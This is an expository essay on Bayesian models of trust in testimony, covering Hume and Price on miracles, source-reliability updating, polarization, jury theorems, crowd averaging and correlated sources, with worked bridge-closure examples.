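A witness's motive can make one false report much more likely than the others. In Laplace's version of the lottery, the witness has a stake in convincing people that a certain ticket won, and when she lies she names it one time in nine. If she reports that this ticket won, the probability that it did is only 0.075, compared with 0.9 if she were disinterested. Price also observed that people would readily believe that ticket 1,500 came out first but would hesitate over ticket 1, although the two are equally likely, because they would suspect someone of trying to surprise them. If a group had bet on a particular number, they would doubt a man who knew of the bet and reported that the number had come up, but would believe a stranger who didn't know of it.

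The same repair works for Hume's comparison. The chance that ticket 297 won and the first witness said so is 9 in 10,000. The chance that another ticket won and she still said 297 is 1 in 10,000. If Hume meant this kind of comparison, his maxim is correct. Earman accepts an equivalent reading but complains that the maxim then amounts to very little, since its only advice is to believe a miracle if the testimony makes it more probable than not. That seems a little harsh, because Price made his mistake about the black ball by leaving out this comparison.

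Earman thinks the details of each case determine whether a miracle is more like the named ticket or the yes-or-no question. A religious enthusiast who is eager to report one particular miracle is close to the witness answering the yes-or-no question, because she was likely to report it even if it hadn't happened. For any such fallible witness, there is some story too improbable to believe on her word. But however improbable a story is, as long as it has some chance of being true, a witness who was sufficiently unlikely to tell it falsely could make it credible. Hume originally wrote that no testimony for a miracle could amount to a probability, and in 1768 he changed this to say that none ever had. Price's book had come out the year before, though Earman finds it unclear whether it prompted the change.

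### When the source might be guessing

These calculations take the 90% as given. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, propose a model for a learner who doesn't know how reliable a source is. They designed it for scientific instruments, but it applies equally well to a stranger.

In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and a randomizing source says yes with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. The source is reliable with probability r and randomizing otherwise. The learner's prior for the claim is h, and before the report the learner treats the truth of the claim and the kind of source as independent.

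The newcomer to town thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the bridge is closed. The newcomer also thinks a passing stranger is as likely to know as to be guessing (r = 0.5), and that a guesser would say "closed" half the time (a = 0.5). The stranger says "closed". The table gives the probability of each way this could have happened, for this newcomer and for a second whose prior is 0.8.

| Bridge | Stranger | Probability of this case and of hearing "closed" | If h = 0.2 | If h = 0.8 |
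|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Reliable | hr | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Closed | Guessing | h(1 − r)a | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Open | Reliable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | Guessing | (1 − h)(1 − r)a | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | | hr + (1 − r)a | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The newcomer has heard "closed", so one of these cases must be the actual one. The new credence that the bridge is closed is the sum of the first two rows divided by the total:

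h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a].

The new credence that the stranger is reliable is the first row divided by the total:

hr / [hr + (1 − r)a].

The first newcomer's credence that the bridge is closed rises from 0.2 to 0.43, while trust in the stranger falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The newcomer treats the report as evidence that the bridge is closed but, because it is surprising, also as evidence that the stranger is guessing. The second newcomer already expected the bridge to be closed, so both figures rise, credence to 0.92 and trust to 0.62.

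A reliable stranger says "closed" whenever the bridge is closed, which the newcomer believes has probability h. A guesser says it with probability a. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds that the stranger is reliable by h/a, so trust rises exactly when h is greater than a. The first newcomer multiplies even odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so trust falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If the stranger had said "open", this newcomer's trust would have risen to 0.62.

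Agreeing with the learner doesn't always earn a source more trust. Suppose people in this town who don't know about a bridge nearly always say it is closed, so that a is 0.9. The second newcomer, with a prior of 0.8, should trust a stranger who says "closed" slightly less than before, at 0.47. An improbable statement need not reduce trust if a guesser would be just as unlikely to make it. When a stranger whom the learner trusts at 0.5 says that ticket 297 won the lottery, h and a are both 0.001, since a guesser could have named any ticket. Trust stays at 0.5, and credence that the ticket won rises from 0.001 to about 0.5. If the stranger instead answers yes to "Did ticket 297 win?", and a guesser would say yes half the time, credence rises only to 0.003 and trust falls to 0.002.

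In the bridge example, the stranger's expected reliability is 75%, so their statement multiplies the odds of a closure by 3, as it would if they were known to be right 75% of the time. But after the surprising answer, the first newcomer should expect this stranger to be right only 64% of the time on an unrelated yes-or-no question.

Bovens and Hartmann's full model also covers a source that reports evidence for a claim instead of the claim itself. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who may tell a patient that he has a disease or that his blood contains a marker for it. If h, r and a are all 0.5, being told he has the disease raises the patient's credence that he has it to 0.75. If the marker is present in three quarters of people with the disease and one quarter of people without it, being told he has the marker raises that credence only to 0.625, because he has to allow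 for a misleading test as well as an unreliable doctor.

### What the model simplifies

Few sources are either perfect or completely random. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, point out that a model that treats them this way represents what the learner knows about a source, and that how the source really behaves may be impossible to find out. This is a fair defence when the learner first meets a source and has no idea how it would go wrong, but it is less convincing once the learner has caught the source in a mistake. Reliable sources in the model never make mistakes, so a single proven error reduces trust to zero. A good doctor who once gave a wrong diagnosis would count as a guesser from then on. Models with a continuous scale of reliability avoid this problem.

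The model also leaves out liars, so a report can never lower the learner's credence in what it asserts. Haenni and Hartmann describe another model, used by Laplace, in which the source either tells the truth or deliberately says the opposite. Suppose the first newcomer thinks there is a 75% chance that the stranger is truthful and a 25% chance that the stranger is lying. On hearing "closed", the newcomer's credence in a closure rises to 0.43, as before. But the stranger is now truthful only if the bridge is closed, so the probability that the stranger is truthful has also fallen to 0.43. The newcomer should therefore lean slightly towards believing the opposite of whatever the stranger says next. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, the newcomer would still lean towards believing the stranger's next report.

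Treating a claim's truth as independent of its source's reliability can also be wrong. Merdes and colleagues give the example of the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. If the claim is true, the people who assert it are probably less reliable. The same problem arises when a stranger says that everyone in this town misleads visitors.

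The most practical problem is finding a value for a, the chance that a guesser would say "closed". The newcomer began without knowing how often the stranger is right, and now needs a as well as r, the chance that the stranger is reliable. With h at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the newcomer's credence after the report is 0.73 if a is 0.1, and 0.35 if a is 0.9. Trust is 0.67 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. The newcomer can estimate a by considering what people say when they don't know, which may be easier than judging an individual stranger.

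### Judging a source by one's own opinion

John Locke told a story, which Price repeats, about a king of Siam who was truthfully told that water in Europe freezes in cold weather and rejected the account as incredible. A learner who follows the model may do much the same. The king had a very low prior for ice, so hearing about it should have lowered his trust in the informant, unless an unreliable informant would have been even less likely to invent it.

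Price attributed the king's disbelief to ignorance. He thought that people should remember how little of nature they have observed, expect to hear strange things about the rest, and look into testimony before rejecting it. In the model's terms, the king's prior was too low for a climate he knew nothing about. This criticizes the king's opinion about water but leaves open whether he was right to let that opinion affect his trust.

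There is a good case that the first newcomer was right to lower his trust in the stranger from 0.5 to 0.29. Suppose he could walk to the bridge and look. If it were closed, his trust would rise to 0.67, and if it were open, his trust would fall to zero. After the stranger's report, he gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, so the weighted average of the two levels of trust is 0.29. Lowering his trust to 0.29 therefore anticipates what a check would be likely to show. Keeping it at 0.5 would ignore a real chance that the stranger had just said something false.

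The lower trust also doesn't reduce the effect of this first report on the newcomer's opinion. Both the first newcomer, who doubted the closure, and the second, who expected it, multiply their odds of a closure by 3. But if the stranger then says yes to an unrelated question, and a guesser would again say yes half the time, the first newcomer should multiply the odds by only 1.8 and the second by 4.2. If the first newcomer's doubt was mistaken, they therefore learn less from a good source on other subjects.

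A learner who counts the same doubt twice does protect an opinion unfairly. The first newcomer might lower their trust in the stranger to 0.29 because the answer is surprising, then use that lower figure to weigh the same answer. Their credence in the closure would be 0.31 when it should be 0.43. Earman accuses Hume of a similar mistake. Hume required the testimony to outweigh the improbability of the event, then said that the weaker side must still be subtracted from the stronger, although the comparison had already accounted for it.

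Even when applied correctly, the method is only as good as the opinion it starts from. In computer simulations, Merdes and colleagues found that learners who revised their trust in this way were hardly more accurate about the claim than learners who never revised it. The newcomer's 0.2 is a sound basis for doubting the stranger if it comes from knowing that the bridge closes one night in five, but not if it comes from something another stranger said that morning, because the newcomer is then using one unchecked source to judge another.

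## Can a learner find out how reliable a source is while relying on it?

A learner can judge a source by its track record or by how well its claims agree with what the learner already believes. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call these the outcome-based and belief-based methods. The outcome-based method works much better, but learners often have no outcomes to check a source's claims against.

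### Counting correct statements

A learner who doesn't know a source's reliability can spread credence over every value from 0 to 1. Statisticians often use a beta distribution for this. Beta(s, f) gives a reliability of x a density proportional to x^(s − 1) × (1 − x)^(f − 1), and its mean is s/(s + f). Each statement that turns out to be correct adds 1 to s, and each mistake adds 1 to f.

Suppose the newcomer starts with Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.67 and makes a reliability near 0.8 twice as probable as one near 0.4. The newcomer then checks ten of the stranger's statements and finds eight correct. The distribution becomes Beta(10, 3), with a mean of 10/13, or 0.77, and its standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.11. If 80 statements out of 100 had been correct, the mean would be 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.04. The starting point soon matters little. A more suspicious newcomer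 who began with Beta(1, 2), which has a mean of 0.33, would reach 0.69 after the ten checks and 0.79 after the hundred.

This assumes that the stranger is equally accurate about open and closed bridges. Otherwise the newcomer needs a separate count for each, just as medical researchers separately measure how often a pregnancy test is right for people who are pregnant and for people who aren't.

Von Sydow and colleagues raise the philosophical worry that this method treats the outcomes as certain. People infer even pregnancy from a growing belly and later a baby, and a Bayesian should perhaps never be completely sure of such a conclusion. The checks would then need checking too, as in Coady's regress.

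The method also works when the newcomer checks the stranger against a source that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the council's website is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the stranger's. If the stranger is right with probability x, the two will agree with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). If they agree 80% of the time, x is 0.875. But the newcomer has to know how often the website is right, and the calculation fails if the council gets its information from the stranger.

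### Comparing reports with existing beliefs

The best-known model of the belief-based method comes from Laputa, a computer simulation that Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson developed. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson 2013) describes how Laputa's simulated people revise their beliefs and their trust in each other. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann's sources, Olsson's can have any reliability from 0 to 1, so they can also be anti-reliable.

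Let h be the learner's credence in a claim, τ(x) the density the learner gives to reliability x, and t the mean of that distribution. When the source asserts the claim, the learner makes two revisions:

new credence = th / [th + (1 − t)(1 − h)]

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [th + (1 − t)(1 − h)].

The first equation is Bayes' rule with mean trust in place of a known reliability. In the second, the top bracket is the probability that a source with reliability x would make this report, given what the learner believes about the claim. The learner becomes more confident in values of x that made the report more likely than average, and less confident in the others.

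In the bridge example, the newcomer starts with a credence of 0.2 that the bridge is closed and a Beta(2, 1) distribution for the stranger's reliability. When the stranger says "closed", the newcomer's credence rises to 0.33 and their mean trust in the stranger falls from 0.67 to 0.58.

The 0.58 is a weighted average of two track-record updates. If the stranger was right, the newcomer should move to Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 0.75. If the stranger was wrong, the newcomer should move to Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5. The newcomer now thinks there is a one in three chance that the stranger was right, so the average is ⅓ × 0.75 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.58. A newcomer using the belief-based method therefore keeps a track record too, but uses their own opinion to decide how much each statement counts as a success or a failure.

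### Ten reports about one claim

Merdes and colleagues tested how well this works, extending simulations they had published in 2018. Each simulated source had a fixed reliability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and made ten reports about a single claim. Each report was drawn independently, so a source with a reliability of 0.7 had a 70% chance of being right each time and could contradict itself. Such a source resembles an electronic road sign that takes a new reading of the bridge every few minutes more than it resembles a stranger.

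The learners began with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and mean trust of about 0.67. Two kinds of learner revised both credence and trust after every report, one using Olsson's equations and the other a version of Bovens and Hartmann's. A third kind revised credence but kept trust at 0.66, and a fourth knew the source's true reliability. The researchers also varied how often the claim was true, in the same 21 steps, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They scored each learner by the squared difference between its final credence and the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false).

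The learners who revised their trust did about as well as the learner who never revised it, and the two models gave almost identical results. Revising trust was slightly harmful when sources were clearly reliable. When sources were anti-reliable, everyone did badly except the learner who knew the true reliability, because a source known to be always wrong is as useful as one known to be always right.

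Olsson's model can represent a source that is always wrong, but a learner using the model can still fail to detect one. Suppose the bridge is open and a broken sign shows "closed" at every reading. After three readings, a learner who started at 0.5 has a credence of 0.90 that the bridge is closed, and mean trust in the sign has risen from 0.67 to 0.75. Trust rose because the first reading led the learner to think the bridge was closed, and the later readings agreed. This is close to what Roxanne did with her fuel gauge. Starting without any trust wouldn't help, because a learner with a credence of 0.5 and mean trust of 0.5 never changes either value.

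In a second set of 441,000 runs, the learners knew how often claims of this kind are true and used that base rate as their prior, which gave them an opinion that didn't come from the source. When the base rate was close to 0 or 1, learners using Olsson's model ended up with a level of trust close to the source's true reliability. They also did noticeably better than the others with anti-reliable sources, although their errors remained large across much of the range.

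But learners who updated their trust did worse than learners with fixed trust when the base rate was extreme and the source very reliable. Suppose the bridge is closed one evening in twenty, and on one of those evenings an accurate sign keeps showing "closed". After two readings, the learner's mean trust in the sign is 0.43. The learner now thinks the sign is wrong more often than right, so a third "closed" lowers their credence that the bridge is closed from 0.10 to 0.08. Merdes and colleagues found that learners in such conditions virtually ignored the source's reports.

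### Why the order of reports matters

Part of this failure comes from processing the reports one at a time. Suppose the newcomer again starts with a credence of 0.2 in a closure and a trust distribution of Beta(2, 1), then sees the sign show "closed" and later "open". Whether the bridge is open or closed, the sign was right once and wrong once. Credence in a closure should therefore return to 0.2, and trust should become Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. But if the newcomer applies Olsson's equations after each reading, credence ends at 0.26, or at 0.25 if "open" comes before "closed".

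After the first reading, the newcomer's opinions about the bridge and the sign are no longer independent, because the sign deserves more trust if the bridge is closed, as it said, than if the bridge is open. Olsson's equations keep one credence about the bridge and one overall distribution of trust in the sign, but drop the connection between them. Joint updating keeps the connection by recording how far to trust the sign in each case, so the order of the readings makes no difference.

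With a Beta(2, 1) prior, joint updating gives a likelihood ratio of (k + 1)/(m + 1) for a closure after the sign has shown "closed" k times and "open" m times. Ten readings of "closed" and none of "open" give a ratio of 11, while a learner with trust fixed at two thirds would double the odds with each reading and reach a ratio of 1,024. Joint updating also prevents the strange result with the accurate sign, because further readings of "closed" can never lower credence in a closure.

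It doesn't identify the broken sign, however. If a sign shows "closed" 80% of the time for years while the bridge stays in the same state, it is either right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time, and more readings can't settle which. The learner's starting distribution made 0.8 four times as probable as 0.2, so the likelihood ratio approaches 4 and stays there. Merdes and colleagues make the general point that the prior for reliability continues to affect the conclusion in this situation, whereas a prior usually matters less as evidence accumulates.

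They also think joint updating demands too much of a learner, who can't foresee everything a source will report and so would have to remember all past reports and recalculate from the original priors whenever a new one arrived. Real people don't do this. Merdes and colleagues add that if the final credence depends only on the initial trust and the whole set of reports, the learner isn't really learning about reliability along the way. That objection seems too strong. Under joint updating, three successive readings of "closed" multiply the odds by 2, 1.5 and 1.33, so earlier readings do affect the weight of the next one. What the learner finds out about the sign also carries over to other bridges.

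### When the source talks about other things

These discouraging results concern a source that reports on only one claim, which the learner never gets to check, but most sources report on many claims.

Suppose the newcomer has checked the stranger's descriptions of ten other bridges. If eight were correct, trust is Beta(10, 3), and hearing that this bridge is closed raises the newcomer's credence from 0.20 to 0.45. If only two were correct, trust is Beta(4, 9), with a mean of 0.31, and the same report lowers credence from 0.20 to 0.10. The newcomer has then identified an anti-reliable source, which none of the simulated learners could do without a base rate. Two checks could be enough for this, since two mistakes would lower mean trust from 0.67 to 0.40.

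Checking a source's record also means that a newcomer loses less trust in a good source when it contradicts one of the newcomer's mistaken opinions. Without any checks, the surprising report lowered mean trust from 0.67 to 0.58. After checks have found eight out of ten statements correct, the same report lowers it only from 0.77 to 0.75.

The newcomer can use many claims to estimate the stranger's reliability without checking any of them. Suppose that one bridge in five is closed on a typical evening, and that the stranger describes a hundred bridges. A stranger who is right 80% of the time will call about 32 of them closed, while one who is right 20% of the time will call about 68 closed. The newcomer can therefore estimate reliability from the number of reported closures, provided that the stranger is equally accurate about open and closed bridges. Without that assumption, 32 closures could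 also come from someone who picks bridges at random and says "closed" about a third of the time. The method is useless if half the bridges are closed, because the expected number of reported closures is then 50 however reliable the stranger is.

So the pessimism applies mainly to isolated claims and to sources whose claims are all hard to check. Checking some of a source's claims helps only if the source is about as reliable on the claims the learner can't check, and reductionists had to assume the same about historians. Von Sydow and colleagues suggest that combining checking with belief-based updating may work better than either alone, but they left testing this to future research.

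### Whether people do this

People seem to judge sources by what they say. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, cites experiments by Collins and colleagues in which people read claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium." In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing each claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. Ratings rose by 1.8 points on average when the source was reliable, such as a clinical nurse specialist, and fell by 0.7 when the source was unreliable, such as a drug addict.

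Another 131 people rated the source before and after hearing the claim. Expected claims raised the source's rating by about 0.5 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.1. When the researchers repeated both experiments with new participants, the first three effects reappeared, but the fall in trust after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

In a further experiment with 416 people, nobody mentioned reliability. Some participants overheard the source make an expected claim and others an unexpected one. All then rated an unrelated claim by the same source, and those who had heard the expected claim rated this second claim about 0.6 points higher.

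The drop after hearing from a drug addict fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, which has no anti-reliable sources. But a rating of how convincing a claim is may not be a credence, since a reader could find a claim less convincing because a bad source made it, without thinking it less likely to be true than before. The experiments also tested the direction in which people revise, not whether they revise by the amount the equations require.

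### How groups split

If people trust those who agree with them, a group can become very confident without learning anything. Olsson simulated 1,000 groups whose members talked to each other but had no outside evidence. Members began slightly inclined to believe a claim and fairly trusting of one another, and they spoke only when they were confident enough. After ten rounds, almost everyone was nearly certain. In a group of two, trust rose with confidence, since each person kept hearing what they expected. Olsson treats each message as a new argument, because it would be odd if merely repeating an opinion had this effect.

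When members distrusted each other, they came to hold opposite views. In one run, two honest people both leaned towards the claim but had mean trust of only 0.38. Each argued for the claim and took the other's argument as evidence against it. One lost enough confidence to start arguing against the claim, which the other took as support for it. They ended up trusting each other even less, with one certain that the claim was true and the other certain that it was false.

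Olsson concludes that polarization can be rational, since it occurs among simulated people who follow Bayes' rule. In one example, Mary and John have credences of 0.75 and 0.25 in a claim. Both think a source is as likely to be biased towards falsehood as towards truth, with mean trust of 0.5. The source repeatedly asserts the claim. The first assertion changes neither credence, but it makes Mary trust the source slightly more and John slightly less. From the second assertion onwards their credences move apart, and after twenty rounds Mary is almost certain that the claim is true and John that it is false.

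This polarization disappears under joint updating. The source has been right every time if the claim is true and wrong every time if it is false. Mary and John both considered those two kinds of source equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however often the source repeats itself, and their credences should stay at 0.75 and 0.25. They should still come to disagree about whether to trust the source on other subjects. The example shows that one-at-a-time updating polarizes people, a weaker conclusion than Olsson's.

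Other polarization remains, even when nobody makes a mistake in reasoning. If Mary begins with mean trust of 0.54 and John with 0.46, a single assertion moves them to 0.78 and 0.22. According to *polarization and disagreement*, a post on a University of Munich blog, Henderson and Gebharter showed in 2021 that even people who start with the same credence can polarize if they differ only about who is reliable. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, whose simulations Olsson discusses, varied initial trust across 285 groups and found that all of them polarized to some degree. When they switched trust updating off, the groups still polarized, but more slowly. Olsson concludes from this that the possibility of anti-reliable sources matters more than changes in trust, because it allows the same report to push people in opposite directions.

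The one advantage of revising trust is speed. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 people who received evidence from the world over 50 steps and, in some groups, also talked to each other. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, people who talked and revised their trust were ahead after about 20 steps. People who talked but kept their trust fixed later overtook them, because some of the groups that revised trust had split into opposing camps and stopped responding to evidence. Quick confidence is useful when someone reports a tiger in the forest, but the researchers disagreed among themselves about how much the speed mattered.

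### Becoming closed to correction

Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, argue that a learner who relies on a few sources can become unable to learn from any others. In their example, the learner starts with a credence of 0.6 that a body of testimony is credible and 0.4 that it isn't. Each instalment has a probability of 0.8 if the testimony is credible and 0.2 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds that the testimony is credible by 4. After three instalments, the learner's credence that it is credible has risen from 0.6 to 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99. Asher and Hunter point out that the instalments need not contain anything new.

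That is also the example's weak point as an account of rational learning. A bad source can repeat itself as easily as a good one, so a repetition should have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the learner at 0.6. But someone who treats every repetition as new evidence would behave like the learner in the example, and an all-day news channel provides many repetitions.

They then consider the other sources, assuming that the learner also regards the favoured testimony as complete, so that anything it leaves out is probably false. As the learner's confidence in that testimony approaches 1, credence in anything reported only by other sources approaches 0. Evidence from those sources then has no effect, even if it is correct.

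The learner could assess sources by general standards, such as whether their predictions come true and whether other sources agree, but Asher and Hunter reply that sources can attack those standards too. They call testimony argumentatively complete if it eventually includes an answer to every objection, including objections to its earlier answers. A skilled climate denier, for example, can always find a way to undercut a careful scientific argument, and then the defence of that argument.

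Asher and Hunter describe a dispute over which sources to trust as a game. An investigator offers the learner reasons to take another source seriously, and the learner must accept any reason they can't answer. If the learner can always find a reply in the testimony they already trust, the investigator has no winning strategy. Asher and Hunter conclude that argument alone cannot free such a learner, though they accept that people sometimes change their minds.

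The proof assumes that the learner has no independent access to the facts, so it doesn't rule out correction by checking. But the paper's own illustration suggests that checking can also fail. During the winter of 2020–21, some Americans dying of Covid-19 refused to believe it was killing them. An observation counts against a source only if the learner accepts that the source got it wrong, and the source may have an explanation ready. If a newcomer drives to the bridge and finds it open, the stranger may say that it reopened a minute ago.

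## When do many sources know more than one?

A newcomer who can't tell how reliable one stranger is can ask several. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how much this helps when a question has two possible answers and the majority decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the two assumptions of his theorem. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently, so learning whether one was right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

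For n voters, that probability is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of n. Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 65% of the time.

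| Voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% | Each right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 51.5% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |

If 10,001 voters are each right only 51% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if voters are each right less than half the time, their majority is less reliable than a single voter. So on a subject that most people get wrong, a learner does better to ask one person than to follow the majority of 101 people.

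The table gives the majority's chances of being right before anyone has voted. Once the votes are in, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the learner has no prior view, every "closed" vote multiplies the odds of a closure by 1.5 and every "open" vote divides them by 1.5. A vote of 51 to 50 therefore makes the winning answer 60% likely, the same as one person's word would, while a vote of 11 to 0 makes it about 99% likely.

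### Sources of different accuracy

The same arithmetic works for sources that are not equally accurate. If a source is right with probability p, whichever answer is true, its answer multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule gives each source a vote with the weight

log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a bus driver who is right 90% of the time says that a bridge is closed, and some passers-by who are each right 60% of the time say that it is open. If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the odds that its source is right, the driver's vote weighs 2.20 and each passer-by's weighs 0.41. The driver outweighs five passers-by, whose votes total 2.03, but not six, whose votes total 2.43. A newcomer with no prior view should therefore have a credence of 0.54 that the bridge is closed if five passers-by disagree with the driver, and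 0.44 if six do. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right less often has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

Giving every source an equal vote can make a group less accurate than its best member. If the driver and two passers-by decide by majority, they are right 79% of the time, while the driver alone is right 90% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such differences in competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better, because new members may be less competent than existing ones. With the right weights, adding independent sources never reduces accuracy. But setting those weights requires knowing how accurate each source is, and estimating that without an answer key is a separate problem.

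### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a number, people can average their guesses instead of voting. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where people guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. According to Karl Pearson's account in *Statistical Investigations*, there were 787 guesses, and Galton expected the sixpenny entry fee and the hope of a prize to discourage jokers. He thought most of the guessers were experienced butchers and farmers. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the 1,198 pounds Galton gave as the ox's weight. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess was exactly right.

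A short piece of algebra shows how a crowd can do better than its members. Let t be the true value, x a member's guess and m the mean of all the guesses. Each member's error, x − t, equals (x − m) + (m − t). Squaring this and averaging over the crowd gives

average of (x − t)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − t)².

The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t), drops out because the guesses' distances from their own mean average zero. Rearranging gives

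crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average of (x − m)². Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and three people guess 1,100, 1,190 and 1,340. The average squared error is 9,900 and the diversity is 9,800, which leaves 100. The mean guess is 1,210, so the crowd's error is indeed 10 pounds.

This identity holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the guessers are independent. It guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error. An individual can still do as well as the crowd, as the person who guessed 1,190 did. Diversity does not help by itself, because someone who guesses 5,000 pounds as a joke adds to the average error as well as to the diversity.

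Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The median of their first guesses was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Across six such questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess only 21% of the time. Averaging the logarithms of the guesses, which reduces the influence of very large ones, raised this to 77%. The best way to combine guesses depends on the kind of errors people make, and here many misjudged the order of magnitude.

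### Sources that err together

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that n sources make errors that average zero and have variance v, and that any two sources' errors have a correlation of c. The variance of their mean error is v × (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The mean of k independent sources would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

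A hundred sources are worth about 9 independent ones if the correlation between them, c, is only 0.1. A thousand are worth 9.9, and the total can never exceed 1/c, or 10. The first ten are worth 5.3, which is more than half of that maximum.

The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes. Suppose that people in a town are right about the bridge 70% of the time on three evenings out of four. On the remaining evenings, somebody has left out an old roadworks sign, and people are right only 30% of the time. Overall, they are right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example, and their errors have a correlation of just 0.125. The majority in a group of 11 is right 71% of the time. In a group of 101, it is right about 75% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. Asking more people won't help, because on misleading evenings the majority of a larger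 group is more likely to be wrong.

This example also shows why Condorcet's theorem is hard to apply even when we take the common influence into account. Among evenings of one kind, people's errors are independent, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also requires each person to be right more than half the time, and on misleading evenings people are right less often than that. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that in such cases large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible. A group's accuracy is limited, roughly, by how often the circumstances that affect everyone point towards the truth.

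### Copying, shared background and shared method

Copying is the most obvious reason sources err together. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Suppose a follower is equally likely to repeat the guru's claim whether it is true or false. For someone who has already heard the guru, the follower's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing that follower, or a thousand such followers, gives no further reason to believe the claim.

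Under Goldman's argument, someone who learned a claim from another person can still add evidence for it. A follower who repeats 90% of a guru's true claims and 60% of his false ones is 1.5 times as likely to repeat a claim if it is true. His agreement is as much evidence as that of an independent source who is right 60% of the time. A scientist who accepts a colleague's result after looking for mistakes in it can therefore add support to it.

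Lorenz and colleagues tested a milder influence than a guru's. Their students worked in groups of 12, gave five successive estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. On some questions they learned nothing about each other's estimates, and on others they saw the group's average or everyone's individual estimates after each round. When students saw this information, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective error barely changed. By the diversity identity, the students' average individual error must have fallen by about as much as the diversity of their estimates. Someone consulting the group gained almost nothing, however, and could easily be misled, because the truth now tended to lie near the edge of the group's range of estimates and the students had become more confident.

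Other researchers have found that learning what others think can help. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) questions Lorenz and colleagues' finding because an earlier study had shown that statistics or arguments from other people improved estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is at the start. According to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, seeing others' votes is helpful if everyone has first voted independently, but harmful otherwise. This fits Goldman's argument, since a person who answers after hearing the others may only be repeating them.

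People who never communicate can still share a background. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they may all have read the same misleading newspaper. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the same problem arises in arguably every courtroom, because all the jurors see the same evidence. If that evidence points to the wrong person, a larger jury is more likely to convict that person.

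Sources can also share a method. In 2011 the OPERA physics collaboration announced that it had measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, points out that repeating the experiment with the same equipment would have convinced few doubters, because they suspected a systematic fault. Another team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so its measurement could expose a fault in OPERA's detector, though it might have missed one in the beam. The official explanation turned out to be a fault in OPERA's detector.

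### Counting by provenance

The provenance of a report is the chain that leads from it back to the observation or source where it began. Counting by provenance means that reports which trace back to one observation count once. Suppose a newcomer gives credence 0.2 to the bridge being closed, then hears from ten passers-by that it is closed. All ten are repeating what they heard from one bus driver, who is right 80% of the time. The newcomer's credence should rise to 0.5, just as if the newcomer had heard only the driver. A newcomer who mistook the passers-by for ten independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, would multiply the odds by 4 ten times and put the odds of a closure at more than 260,000 to 1.

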